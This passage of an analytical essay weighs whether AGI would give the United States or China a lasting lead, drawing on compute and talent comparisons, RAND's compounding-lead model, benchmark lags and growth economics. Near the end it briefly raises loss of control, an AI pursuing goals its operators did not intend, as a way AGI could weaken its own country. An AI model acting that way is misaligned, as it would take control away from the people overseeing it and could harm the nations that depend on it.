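| 1,000,000 / 1,000,000 | Square root | China 5.5 to 1 | China 1.1 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 / 200,000 | Square root | China 2.4 to 1 | US 2.1 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 / 200,000 | People must do 10% | China 5.0 to 1 | China 1.2 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 / 200,000 | People must do 1% | US 2.0 to 1 | US 1.7 to 1 |

The two countries have similar numbers of AI researchers, so the result usually depends on compute. Even on the square-root assumption, an American lead in AI workers of just over 1.2 to 1 would be enough to close the gap. Including the conference authors whom Carnegie couldn't trace would make both countries' totals about two and a half times as large, but would hardly change these ratios unless those authors were split very unevenly between the two countries.

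The exception is when people must do a tenth of the work. Neither country could then use all its AI workers, and the ratio between the two countries would again match the ratio of their human researchers. In that case, recruiting a few hundred more Chinese researchers would help the United States more than building another large data centre.

### Which work fits which assumption?

AI workers come closest to simply adding to the human workforce in software and parts of mathematics, where a computer can check much of the work. Epoch AI estimates that debugging that takes a software engineer an hour might cost $50 to $100 in wages, while GPT-5 could do a task of that size for $1 to $10, if it could do it at all. A country with few programmers but plenty of compute could do very well in these fields.

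Adding workers has diminishing returns even in such fields, because some steps have to wait for others. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, applies this to AI research with millions of virtual researchers. Diminishing returns make each addition to the American lead worth less. If the first 200,000 AI researchers do most of the useful work that can be done in parallel, the next 800,000 add much less per researcher.

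Counting AI workers as additions to the human workforce works poorly for laboratory science. Amodei says that cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, that experiments often have to be done in sequence, and that clinical trials can take years. Particle physicists have more theories than they can test, because accelerators produce too little data to choose between them. He compares this to an air force hiring more pilots when it has run out of planes.

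He nevertheless thinks biology has a shortage of brilliant people. He estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, come about once a year and arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei believes that with many more talented researchers, biology could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

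If he is right, AI could replace the people who have the ideas but would still need laboratories, technicians and patients. Laboratory capacity would then take the place of top people in the square-root formula, and the United States would be held back less by a shortage of top biologists than by a shortage of laboratories. Amodei expects AI to get around some of these limits eventually, for example by finding ways to use cells in a dish for experiments that now require live animals. Until then, even a million AI biologists would have to wait much of the time for experimental results.

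Manufacturing depends even more on things other than top talent. An AI engineer can design a battery or a robot, but somebody has to make the parts, run the production line and find out why some units fail. Brookings finds that China has a sizable advantage in robots, self-driving vehicles and other physical uses of AI because its hardware industries overlap and it can manufacture cheaply at scale. Even if AI replaced every top engineer the United States lacks, the country could still have too few factories to build what the AI designed.

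## Would a lead in AGI last?

Factories take years to build. If an American lead in AGI lasted only a few months, it would end before the United States could build much with it, and China would still have its larger pool of talent.

In earlier technologies, followers have usually caught up with leaders by copying them and investing. People who expect the same of AGI disagree mainly about how long it would take. Others expect a lead to grow, because the leader could use its AI to develop better AI, or spend its extra income on more chips.

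The most extreme result of a compounding lead is a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as technological and other advantages great enough for one actor "to achieve complete world domination". Washington policy circles later adopted the idea. A country could be far richer and far better at AI than its rivals and still lack such an advantage because those rivals have nuclear weapons.

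### Amodei's two worlds

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which Amodei published in January 2025, argued that access to chips would determine how many countries had AGI. DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, and Nvidia's shares had fallen by about 17%. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost all things to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips. He expected American companies to have those chips, but was unsure whether China could get them too.

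Amodei wrote that if China also built AGI, the two countries would not necessarily stay balanced. He thought China could probably direct more talent, capital and focus to military uses, which could help it take a commanding lead. This is a version of the talent argument, in which the country with more people could win once both have equally good AI.

If China couldn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Amodei thought it unclear whether that would last. But AI can help to build smarter AI, so he thought a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He therefore wanted strict export controls, which would also help his own company against Chinese competitors.

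Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued the opposite, that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. Amodei denied that scarcity was the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. The company reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which he guessed was a third to a half as many as the major American developers had.

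Amodei's essay also helps to explain why followers catch up. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model about 17 months later, or sooner if its compute was growing. He judged that DeepSeek's V3 model came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. Leaders stay ahead because they spend the savings on training smarter models.

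China has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in total, which would come close to the "millions of chips" in Amodei's essay only if the government pooled them. The United States has about seven times as many, so the situation in late 2026 doesn't clearly match either of the two worlds he describes.

### How RAND models a lead

Sytsma studies decisive economic advantage, a kind of dominance that doesn't require conquest. A country has this advantage when its lead keeps widening by itself and the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time. He makes no claim about whether the leader could turn this into military or political power.

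His model has a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

- *x* is the gap in technology, or how good each side's AI and production methods are.
- *z* is the gap in deployment, or how widely each side uses AI in its economy.
- *h* is the gap in hardware available to run AI.
- *y* is the gap in income.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means they are level, and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. Once the initial head start is over, three equations give the yearly change in *x*, *z* and *h*, marked with a dash:

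- *x*′ = *a* × *x* + β × (*z* or *h*, whichever is smaller)
- *z*′ = *b* × *z* + ρ × *x* − τ × (the amount by which *z* exceeds *h*)
- *h*′ = *c* × *h* + μ × *y*

The most important number is *a*. If it is negative, the follower copies faster than the leader pulls ahead. At a value of −0.14, the technology gap would halve in about five years without other influences. If *a* is positive, AI improves itself faster than the follower can copy. Using AI also generates data and experience that improve it, and β measures this effect, which requires hardware to run the AI on.

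In the second equation, better AI increases deployment (ρ), while a shortage of hardware limits it (τ). In the third, the richer side can afford more hardware (μ). Sytsma assumes that *b* and *c* are always negative, so leads in deployment and hardware shrink unless something else renews them.

Sytsma calculates the income gap *y* from the other gaps, so it has no such equation. When investment is slow, the calculation also includes a gap in capital. With enough hardware and fast investment, *y* is *x* + *z*, so a leader with technology twice as good, and twice the effective labour from deploying AI, would have four times the income. Sytsma gets four cases by varying whether there is enough hardware and whether investment is fast.

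| | Enough hardware | Too little hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | Technology and deployment can drive each other upwards | Hardware slows the leader, unless its extra income soon buys more |
| Slow investment | The same leads compound, but the income gap opens later | Income, hardware and technology can still reinforce one another, with delays |

With enough hardware, a lead compounds even if *a* is negative, as long as β × ρ is greater than *a* × *b*. If *a* and *b* are both −0.15, for example, their product is 0.0225. The lead then fades if β and ρ are both 0.1, since their product is 0.01, but compounds if both are 0.2, since their product is 0.04. Nobody has measured these numbers, and modest differences in them can reverse the outcome.

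When hardware is too scarce and investment is fast, the lead compounds if β × μ is greater than *a* × (*c* + μ). With the same *a*, β at 0.2, *c* at −0.15 and μ at 0.05, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.015, so a lead that would compound with plenty of hardware fades. A larger μ reverses this, because the leader then uses its income to buy enough hardware to end its shortage faster than the follower can.

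### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run and drawing most of the inputs at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. He treated a run as extreme if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If the two started level, the leader's annual growth would have to be about 26 percentage points higher to reach that ratio in 20 years. A leader that spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware would then be spending ten times the follower's entire income.

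| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead compounds, gap under 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

The lead compounded in about 79% of all runs and reached 100-fold in 51%. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed how often leads faded. In runs where the lead compounded without reaching 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years, so a lead can be "decisive" in Sytsma's sense and still look unremarkable for decades.

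The 79% depends heavily on the range he chose for *a*. He drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five runs out of eight. With the ranges he chose for the other parameters, the lead always compounds when *a* is positive. In the runs where *a* was negative, more than half of the leads faded.

The extreme outcomes depend on *a* even more. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive *a*. More than three-quarters of runs with a positive *a* reached that gap, compared with about one in 18 of those with a negative *a*. The model is therefore most useful for identifying what matters, which is whether AI accelerates its own development faster than rivals can copy it, but it can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

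The top of the range for *a* is partly guesswork. Sytsma starts from estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that software progress in AI has been equivalent to doubling compute every six months, and that automating AI research could make it three to six times as fast. He takes a fourfold speed-up and assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up stays out of the follower's reach. This gives 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.50. If rivals could copy almost everything, *a* could easily be negative.

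### Can the follower stop it?

Sytsma also tested whether two strategies could prevent a 100-fold gap if the follower adopted them once the leader was five times as rich. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure. Ecosystem containment uses technical standards and purchasing rules to limit the spread of the leader's AI in other countries.

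| Strategy | Avoided if *a* is positive | Avoided if *a* is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

The right-hand column covers only about 80 runs, so small differences in it mean little. When AI was accelerating its own development, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps if it began early enough, but its effect fell quickly with delay.

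These results are a poor guide to current American export controls because in the simulations the follower restricts the leader. If the United States led, that would mean China trying to cut off American chips and supply chains. The finding that delay is harmful gives China a reason to act soon, whether or not an American lead would last.

### Testing the assumptions

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. In an appendix, he relaxes this with a formula for how much the effective workforce grows when a country adds 1% more AI:

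growth in per cent = *A*^ε ÷ (1 + *A*^ε), where ε = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here *A* is the amount of AI labour for each unit of human labour, and σ measures how easily one replaces the other. Suppose *A* is 100. With perfect replacement, adding 1% more AI increases the effective workforce by 0.99%. If σ is 2, so that AI is a good but imperfect substitute, the increase is 0.91%. Sytsma concludes that imperfect replacement weakens the feedback while people still matter, but that the difference shrinks as AI spreads, so imperfect replacement wouldn't necessarily prevent a decisive economic advantage.

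Sytsma's conclusion holds only if σ is above 1. If AI and people are complements, with σ at 0.5 for example, 1% more AI increases the effective workforce by only about 0.01%. The leader would then gain almost nothing from adding more AI, because it would have no people left to work with the additional AI. A country with many more top people would reach that limit later. The appendix doesn't cover this possibility, and Sytsma reports no simulations with imperfect replacement.

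The model also leaves out differences in population. It measures income per person, so a follower with four times as many people could be 100 times poorer per person but only 25 times poorer in total. That would still be a huge disadvantage, but China would fall behind more slowly in total resources than in the model's headline figures.

Sytsma also assumes that AGI works reliably and stays under its operators' control. A leader that had to withdraw an unsafe system would lose time, while the follower could learn from the failure. If neither country could control its AGI, it would matter much less which one led.

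Sytsma's equations also keep the speed of catching up constant, although a follower has more to copy when it is far behind. If copying sped up as the gap grew, some of the runaway leads would level off. He notes that the final gap could still be very large.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers can measure how long the best Chinese models take to match older American ones. Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is a good proxy for comparing the two countries because the leading open-weight models in 2026 have been Chinese. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares the countries directly. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) evaluated a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model's hacking abilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading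 Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also published in July. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has more recent estimates.

| Measured by | Published in 2026 | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | July | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
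| Epoch AI | October | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates agree fairly well given how different the tests are, but they are too imprecise to show a clear trend. AISI's range was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025, so the cyber gap had narrowed by July. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, reports that the gap on Epoch's index has stayed at roughly three to seven months since R1.

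In his January 2025 essay, Amodei expected export controls to greatly increase America's advantage in computing clusters. He also thought that several companies could produce good reasoning models only briefly, before the cost rose. So far, neither change seems to have made China's lag in months much longer.

The four-month figure is a low estimate of the open models' lag. Epoch AI counted an open model as level with an older closed model unless the closed model's score was higher by a statistically significant margin. If it had required the open model to score higher, the lag would have been six months. The average gap in scores was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

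The lag also depends on which tasks the testers choose. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 got 91% on a public set of difficult science questions, level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On CAISI's private test of translating programs into other programming languages, it scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but on this test it was well below even the older Opus 4.6. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the private result is probably the better guide to how they perform on new work.

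Interconnects criticizes both CAISI and Epoch AI for giving models only simple tools, without the coding software that developers train them to use. That could distort the comparison in either direction. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that Z.ai's newer GLM 5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue soar. If a slightly older model is good enough for the job, a follower can capture much of the economic value of AI without having the best one.

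For AGI, the gap between unreleased models may matter more than the gap between released ones. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models. If an American company kept an AGI for its own research, public tests would show a normal lag while the real lag grew.

### How AI spreads

Chinese developers don't have to reinvent everything. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The new model can acquire abilities for far less than they cost to develop the first time. Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models, so we can't infer from his estimate of 7 to 10 months how much of its progress was independent.

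Distillation requires access to the stronger model's answers. A company could prevent it by keeping its best model private, but then it couldn't sell access to that model. Governments might accept the lost revenue for the sake of national security more readily than investors would.

Stealing the model would be faster. A model with a trillion trained parameters, or weights, takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, which fits on a portable drive. The thief would have the finished model at once but would still need chips to run it. They also might not know how to build the next one, so their copy would soon be out of date if progress was fast.

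Employees who change jobs take that know-how with them. Few Chinese researchers at American institutions have returned to China, but the founder of Moonshot AI did. Sytsma doesn't model staff movement separately. Such movement could also favour the leader. He notes that if AI made one country much richer, that country might attract immigrants who increased its advantage.

Published models and methods spread in both directions between the United States and China. Amodei expected American laboratories to adopt any of DeepSeek's efficiency improvements that they hadn't already discovered. AISI points out that a developer can't take back a model's weights once it has published them. A country that wanted to protect a lead would therefore have to stop its own companies from publishing their best models.

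### What a few months are worth

The same lag in months can mean a small or an enormous difference in ability, depending on how fast AI improves. If AI software keeps doubling in efficiency, the leader's software will be 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) times as efficient as the follower's. Sytsma cites estimates that the doubling time has recently been about six months and could fall to one or two months if AI took over AI research.

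| Doubling time | Advantage from a 4-month lag | Advantage from a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 11 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times |

If software efficiency keeps improving at its recent pace, a four-month lag amounts to a much smaller gap than America's sevenfold lead in compute. If efficiency doubled every month, the same lag would amount to a 16-fold gap, more than twice the lead in compute. But a model that uses compute 16 times as efficiently isn't necessarily 16 times as useful.

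The table assumes that the lag stays the same. That would happen if the follower got the same acceleration a few months later, in which case the advantage would disappear soon after progress slowed. But suppose that only the leader could automate AI research. If its doubling time fell to two months while the follower's stayed at six, a lag of 4 months would grow to 28 within a year. A positive *a* in the RAND model represents this situation, which distillation, theft and staff movement all make less likely.

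Progress could also be limited to software while the physical economy moved at its usual speed. Sytsma uses construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. A leader a few months ahead couldn't finish building either before the follower caught up, unless the leader's AI made construction much faster.

Wei Dai suggested on LessWrong that the leader could still use that time for sabotage. A cyberattack can take only days, and a short lead in hacking might be enough if the target's defences were a generation behind. An American lead of a few months could therefore matter most as an opportunity to attack, and China would have reason to fear it even if the United States intended only to do more research.

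## Does more talent make a country more powerful?

The talent argument relies on a slower use of AGI than a cyberattack. AI would do the work of extra researchers, making the country that runs it richer and better armed over the years. That works only if extra researchers make a country more powerful, and the evidence for this is weaker than people who compare countries by their number of geniuses tend to assume.

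### What more researchers add

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, explains growth with an ideas production function, which he sets out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021):

growth rate of ideas = *R*^λ ÷ *A*^β

*R* is the number of researchers, and *A* is the stock of ideas, which economists usually estimate from productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If it is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace of discovery. If it is 0.5, many of the newcomers chase the same discoveries as everyone else, and the pace rises by only 41%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. (It has nothing to do with the β in RAND's model.)

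American data fit a β of about 3 if λ is 1. With those values, ideas grow by 1% a year when the number of researchers grows by 3% a year. Suppose a country doubles its researchers overnight and their number then keeps growing at 3% a year.

| Years after the doubling | Growth rate of ideas | Stock of ideas compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | Level |
| 10 | 1.6% | 8% higher |
| 23 | 1.3% | 14% higher |
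| 50 | 1.1% | 21% higher |
| Eventually | 1.0% | 26% higher |

The rate of progress doubles at first, but the easier discoveries run out sooner and growth falls back to 1%. The country ends up 26% ahead of its old path, a gain equal to 23 years of progress at the old rate, and it takes about 20 years to get halfway there. By the same calculation, the fourfold advantage that Lin inferred from China's population would eventually give China only 59% more ideas than the United States, and Hsu's ratio of 30 to 1 would give it about three times as many.

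Talent counts for more in some fields than in others. Jones estimates a β of only about 0.2 for Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would eventually put 32 times as many transistors on a chip, or about ten years' progress. But keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort by the end of the period studied as in the early 1970s. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern across a broad range of cases: growth continued only because research effort rose fast enough to offset its falling productivity.

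Growth theory's best argument for artificial researchers is that if ideas keep getting harder to find, someone has to keep adding researchers, and few rich countries have a growing supply of young people. Jones thinks AI that replaced people in research could speed up growth. He also mentions "finding new Einsteins", people in China and India whose talent the world missed because their countries were poor.

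### Ideas cross borders

Ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much for everyone else. A company has to buy a computer for each worker, but the code for a spreadsheet has to be written only once. But the comparison between China's ideas and America's assumed that each country could use only its own.

Jones therefore warns against applying his equation to single countries. Singapore and Luxembourg, for example, do not grow only through the discoveries of their own researchers. In the long run nearly every country benefits from ideas from elsewhere, so a Chinese Einstein would make Americans richer too. American AI companies already rely on residual networks, which came from a laboratory in Beijing.

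The world benefits when ideas spread, but extra researchers increase a country's *relative* power only if other countries can't use their ideas for a while, either because the ideas are secret or because using them takes know-how that others lack. A hundred able people working on unpublished AI methods or submarine detection could matter more to the rivalry than several thousand publishing good mathematics, a difference that a total headcount doesn't show.

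### Test scores and economic growth

Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann produced the best-known evidence that a nation's skills affect its economic growth. For their 2012 paper, *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?*, they put scores from international mathematics and science tests since the 1960s on a common scale and averaged them for each of 50 countries. They then compared these averages with growth in output per person from 1960 to 2000, holding constant each country's initial income and years of schooling.

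Countries that scored one standard deviation higher on tests, or 100 points on the PISA scale, grew about two percentage points a year faster. A lead of 50 points would therefore mean one extra point of growth a year, which would make a country 49% richer after 40 years than it would otherwise have been. After accounting for test scores, years of schooling explained almost none of the difference in growth, so what pupils learned mattered more than how long they spent in school.

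They also looked at top pupils, the closest this literature gets to the talent argument. An increase of 2.5 percentage points in the share of pupils scoring above 600 was associated with about 0.3 percentage points of extra annual growth. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share scoring above 400, a basic level, was associated with about the same gain. Top pupils also made more difference in countries where most other pupils had basic skills. But 600 points is only one standard deviation above the OECD average, so this is evidence about good engineers and managers rather than the people Hsu was counting, who are four standard deviations above average.

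It is hard to tell whether learning causes the growth, because rich countries can afford better schools, and competent governments may produce both good schools and good economies. Hanushek and Woessmann tried to address this problem in several ways. For example, they found that scores from the early tests predicted growth after 1980. They also found that immigrants to the United States who had been to school in high-scoring countries earned more, while those from the same countries who went to American schools showed no such pattern. Good government in the immigrants' home countries can't easily explain this second result.

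The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Leaving out East Asia cuts the estimate by roughly a third, and so does controlling for property rights and openness to trade. Many of the pupils whose scores were averaged also took their tests too late to have contributed much to growth before 2000. In a 2017 paper, Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye compared scores with growth in later years and found a much weaker relationship. Jones would add that education has a "level effect", meaning that better schooling makes a workforce more productive by a fixed amount, after which growth returns to its earlier rate. Forty years of data can't easily distinguish that from permanently faster growth.

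Even taken at face value, these results don't support Lin's claim that the absolute number of geniuses is what counts. Hanushek and Woessmann studied averages and shares, and the outcome they measured was output per person. Their equation predicts the same growth for Finland and China if both start with the same income, schooling and scores.

### Japan

The number of exceptional people in a country does not decide whether it leads in technology. Japan has high test scores, stable democratic institutions and the rule of law, yet the United States leads. In PISA 2006, the tests Hsu used, Japan averaged 523 in mathematics and the United States 474. With Hsu's cutoff of 860 and standard deviation of 90, Japan would have about 12,000 exceptional people and the United States about 2,700.

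Japan has fewer than half as many people as the United States, but this method still credits it with four times as many exceptional people. Because the counts already allow for Japan's size, defenders of the talent argument can't dismiss the comparison by replying that China has more than ten times as many people as Japan. Either a four-to-one advantage in exceptional people isn't enough to make a country more powerful, or the method doesn't identify such people, in which case we shouldn't trust it for China either.

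Comparing output per person removes the effect of population size. On these figures, exceptional people are ten times as common in Japan as in the United States. Yet Japanese output per person is only about three fifths of the American level after adjusting for prices, and Japan does no better on output per hour worked. This counts against the idea that having a high share of talented people, as measured by tests, makes a country unusually productive. Jones's theory doesn't predict that more geniuses per head would make Japan richer than America, because ideas cross borders.

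Japan did grow very fast, though, for most of the period that Hanushek and Woessmann studied. In 1995 its economy was more than 70% as large as America's at market exchange rates, with less than half the people. Its companies overtook American ones in memory chips during the 1980s.

The reply about population is right in one respect. As in Weinberg's argument, China could have a much larger economy than the United States without matching its output per person. Reaching Japan's level, three fifths of America's, would be enough. The United States should probably worry more about that larger economy than about Chinese geniuses, because China could build it without exceptional people.

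### Spreading technology through an economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has a theory that explains why Japan stalled. He argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country's rise depends less on dominating the newest industries, as is commonly thought, than on how widely it uses general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, which improve many industries at once. These technologies take decades to spread, and the country that invents one may not be the one that benefits most.

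Ding studies three industrial revolutions.

- **Britain, from the late 18th century.** France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools. Britain had a much wider supply of mechanics who could build, install and repair iron machinery.
- **The United States, from about 1870.** Germany led in chemistry and in scientific research generally. American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across manufacturing, helped by a large number of practically trained mechanical engineers, and it was America that overtook Britain.
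- **Japan and the United States, from about 1960.** Japan did extremely well in consumer electronics and memory chips. The United States put computers to use across more of its economy and trained far more software engineers, and Japan never caught up.

If Ding is right, it is a mistake to base the talent argument on elite scientists. The countries that came out ahead in his three cases had many competent engineers, and in two of those cases a rival was at least as strong in elite science. AGI would then add more to national power as millions of cheap, competent engineers than as a few thousand geniuses, and such engineers are also easier to build.

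China looks less formidable on this measure. *How China's Human Capital Impacts Its National Competitiveness* (2022), a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, projected that Chinese universities would produce more than 77,000 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2025, compared with about 40,000 in the United States, including 16,000 earned by international students. But most Chinese workers never finished high school, and the Chinese government expected a shortage of nearly 30 million skilled workers in ten manufacturing fields by 2025.

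China also wastes some of the talent it has. Its household registration system, the *hukou*, limits rural migrants' access to schools and health care in cities, which keeps people from moving to where they would be most productive. In a survey of more than 30,000 college graduates between 2010 and 2015, 62.5% named the government or the state sector as their preferred employer, and state-owned companies tend to be less productive than private ones. These problems hold China back now, but reform could make it much stronger even if its pool of talent didn't grow.

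Three cases are a small sample, and a historian could interpret each of them differently. The more serious problem is that AGI may not spread like earlier technologies. Factories took decades to electrify partly because engineers had to redesign them, and a competent AGI could do much of the equivalent redesign itself. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* argues instead that AI needs many complementary innovations before it pays off, and that these spread only as fast as people and societies change. Managers, regulators and customers may therefore be slow to adapt even if the technology advances quickly. Both views could be right in different industries, with software companies changing within months and hospitals taking years.

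### Who uses AI more?

China's government promotes adoption through its "AI+" initiative, and many analysts think China is ahead in spreading AI. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* casts doubt on whether anyone can tell. It compares three surveys whose results conflict on which country leads.

| Measure | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI (SAS) | July 2024 | 83% | 65% |
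| Use of AI (McKinsey) | March 2025 | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Working-age people using AI (Microsoft) | November 2025 | 15.4%, or 150 million | 26.3%, or 58 million |
| Factory robots in operation | 2024 | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. An organisation can count as "using" generative AI when one department has tried a chatbot, and in the SAS survey American organisations were slightly ahead in fully implementing it. Microsoft counts people instead of organisations. It also starts from data on its own products and adjusts for their market share, which is harder in a country where people mostly use Chinese apps. The surveys are also old for a technology spreading this fast.

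The choice between shares and totals matters as much as the choice of survey. By Microsoft's figures, an American is 1.7 times as likely to use AI as a Chinese person, but China has 2.6 times as many users. Similarly, China has more than five times as many factory robots as the United States, but only about 1.2 times as many per person. The share is the better measure for productivity, while military production depends more on totals.

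The Cipher Brief opinion piece *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that China is probably winning the competition to spread AI. Its evidence includes more than 100 million daily users for ByteDance's Doubao chatbot and over 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. These numbers are less impressive than they look. China has 1.1 billion internet users, so Doubao reaches roughly a tenth of them each day, and the Qwen downloads are worldwide. For instance, Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, which adds to American adoption.

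The United States leads in cloud computing, through which most companies would run AI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon hold more than half of the world cloud infrastructure market, while relatively few Chinese companies use the cloud, so their software is harder to upgrade at scale. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. It's unclear from the surveys whether that's true of AI, but robots are the one area in the table where China's lead is hard to dispute.

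### Five routes from AGI to power

In the CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes proposes five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and downstream political effects. He expects all five to work in complicated ways and to have limits, and he thinks the debate "often veers into the fantastical".

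Growth is the mechanism on which forecasts differ most. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that "weak links" hold growth back, because production needs many tasks and the slowest ones limit total output. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so in a model like theirs even an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that their preliminary figures put output 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. In RAND's simulations of the economy from 2025 to 2045, embracing AI agents adds 3.8 percentage points to growth.

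In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner considers growth of tens of per cent a year plausible once robots can do physical work. At 20% a year, an economy grows sixfold in a decade, which would settle the rivalry. The extra 4% by 2040 that Jones and Tonetti estimate would hardly be noticeable. Their estimate may well be too low for AGI, because they fit their model to American history since the 1950s, when machines took over one kind of task at a time. An AGI that could do all cognitive work would remove many weak links at once. But physical work would remain a weak link until robots could do it, and Aschenbrenner acknowledges that frictions could slow things down.

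A country could gain influence over information by supplying the assistants that people in other countries use to read, search and write. Its government could press the supplier to favour the government's version of events. This influence is limited because users can switch, especially when several good open-weight models are available. CNAS recommends that Washington limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offer alternatives compatible with democracy, which makes sense only if other countries still have a choice.

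Aschenbrenner's military case involves millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, which factories would have to make, and China has far more factory robots than the US. A rival might also doubt that the weapons exist. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026) reports Stokes's point that AI is in many ways harder to monitor than a nuclear programme, because chips, data centres and skilled staff are also used in civilian work. A nuclear test proves that a country has the bomb, but a country with AGI might have to reveal some of its best weapons before a rival believed in them enough to back down.

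Loss of control differs from the other mechanisms because it could weaken the country that builds AGI. If an AI pursued goals its operators hadn't intended, that country might suffer first, and China and the United States could both lose. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links may speed up the dangers of AI even as they slow its benefits. Production requires every link in a chain to work, but breaking one link can do great harm. AI that is superhuman only at software could therefore help somebody hack a financial system long before it made a country much richer.

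The political effects depend on what AGI does to jobs and social cohesion. If it causes mass unemployment, the country that automates fastest would face it first, and a government busy with unrest at home has less power to use abroad. CNAS wants the United States to prepare programmes that cushion the shock. The American system may do this better or worse than the Chinese one, and history is little help in predicting which.

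*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, covers similar topics under three headings: deterrence and force, the resources behind national power, and how well states understand and adapt to events. It has no separate heading for loss of control.

CNAS argues that none of this makes dominance automatic, and that turning AGI into power could sometimes be unworkable. Its condition about cost matters especially for talent, because China's alternative to AI is a large supply of its own engineers. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI chemist costs $400 a day to run and an equally good Chinese chemist costs $100 a day to employ. The United States could match China's chemists with AI, but it would pay four times as much. Running costs would have to fall by three quarters to close the gap.

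## Are the United States and China racing to AGI?

According to the talent argument, the United States should reach AGI first. Doing so is urgent mainly if China is also trying to reach it, which people in Washington often assume.

The United States and China are in a race to AGI only if both are aiming at it, each knows that the other is, and the first to reach it would win something that the second couldn't. The two countries watch each other closely. The leading American AI companies and a few Chinese ones are aiming at AGI, but it's much less clear that either government is. It's even more doubtful that coming first would win much.

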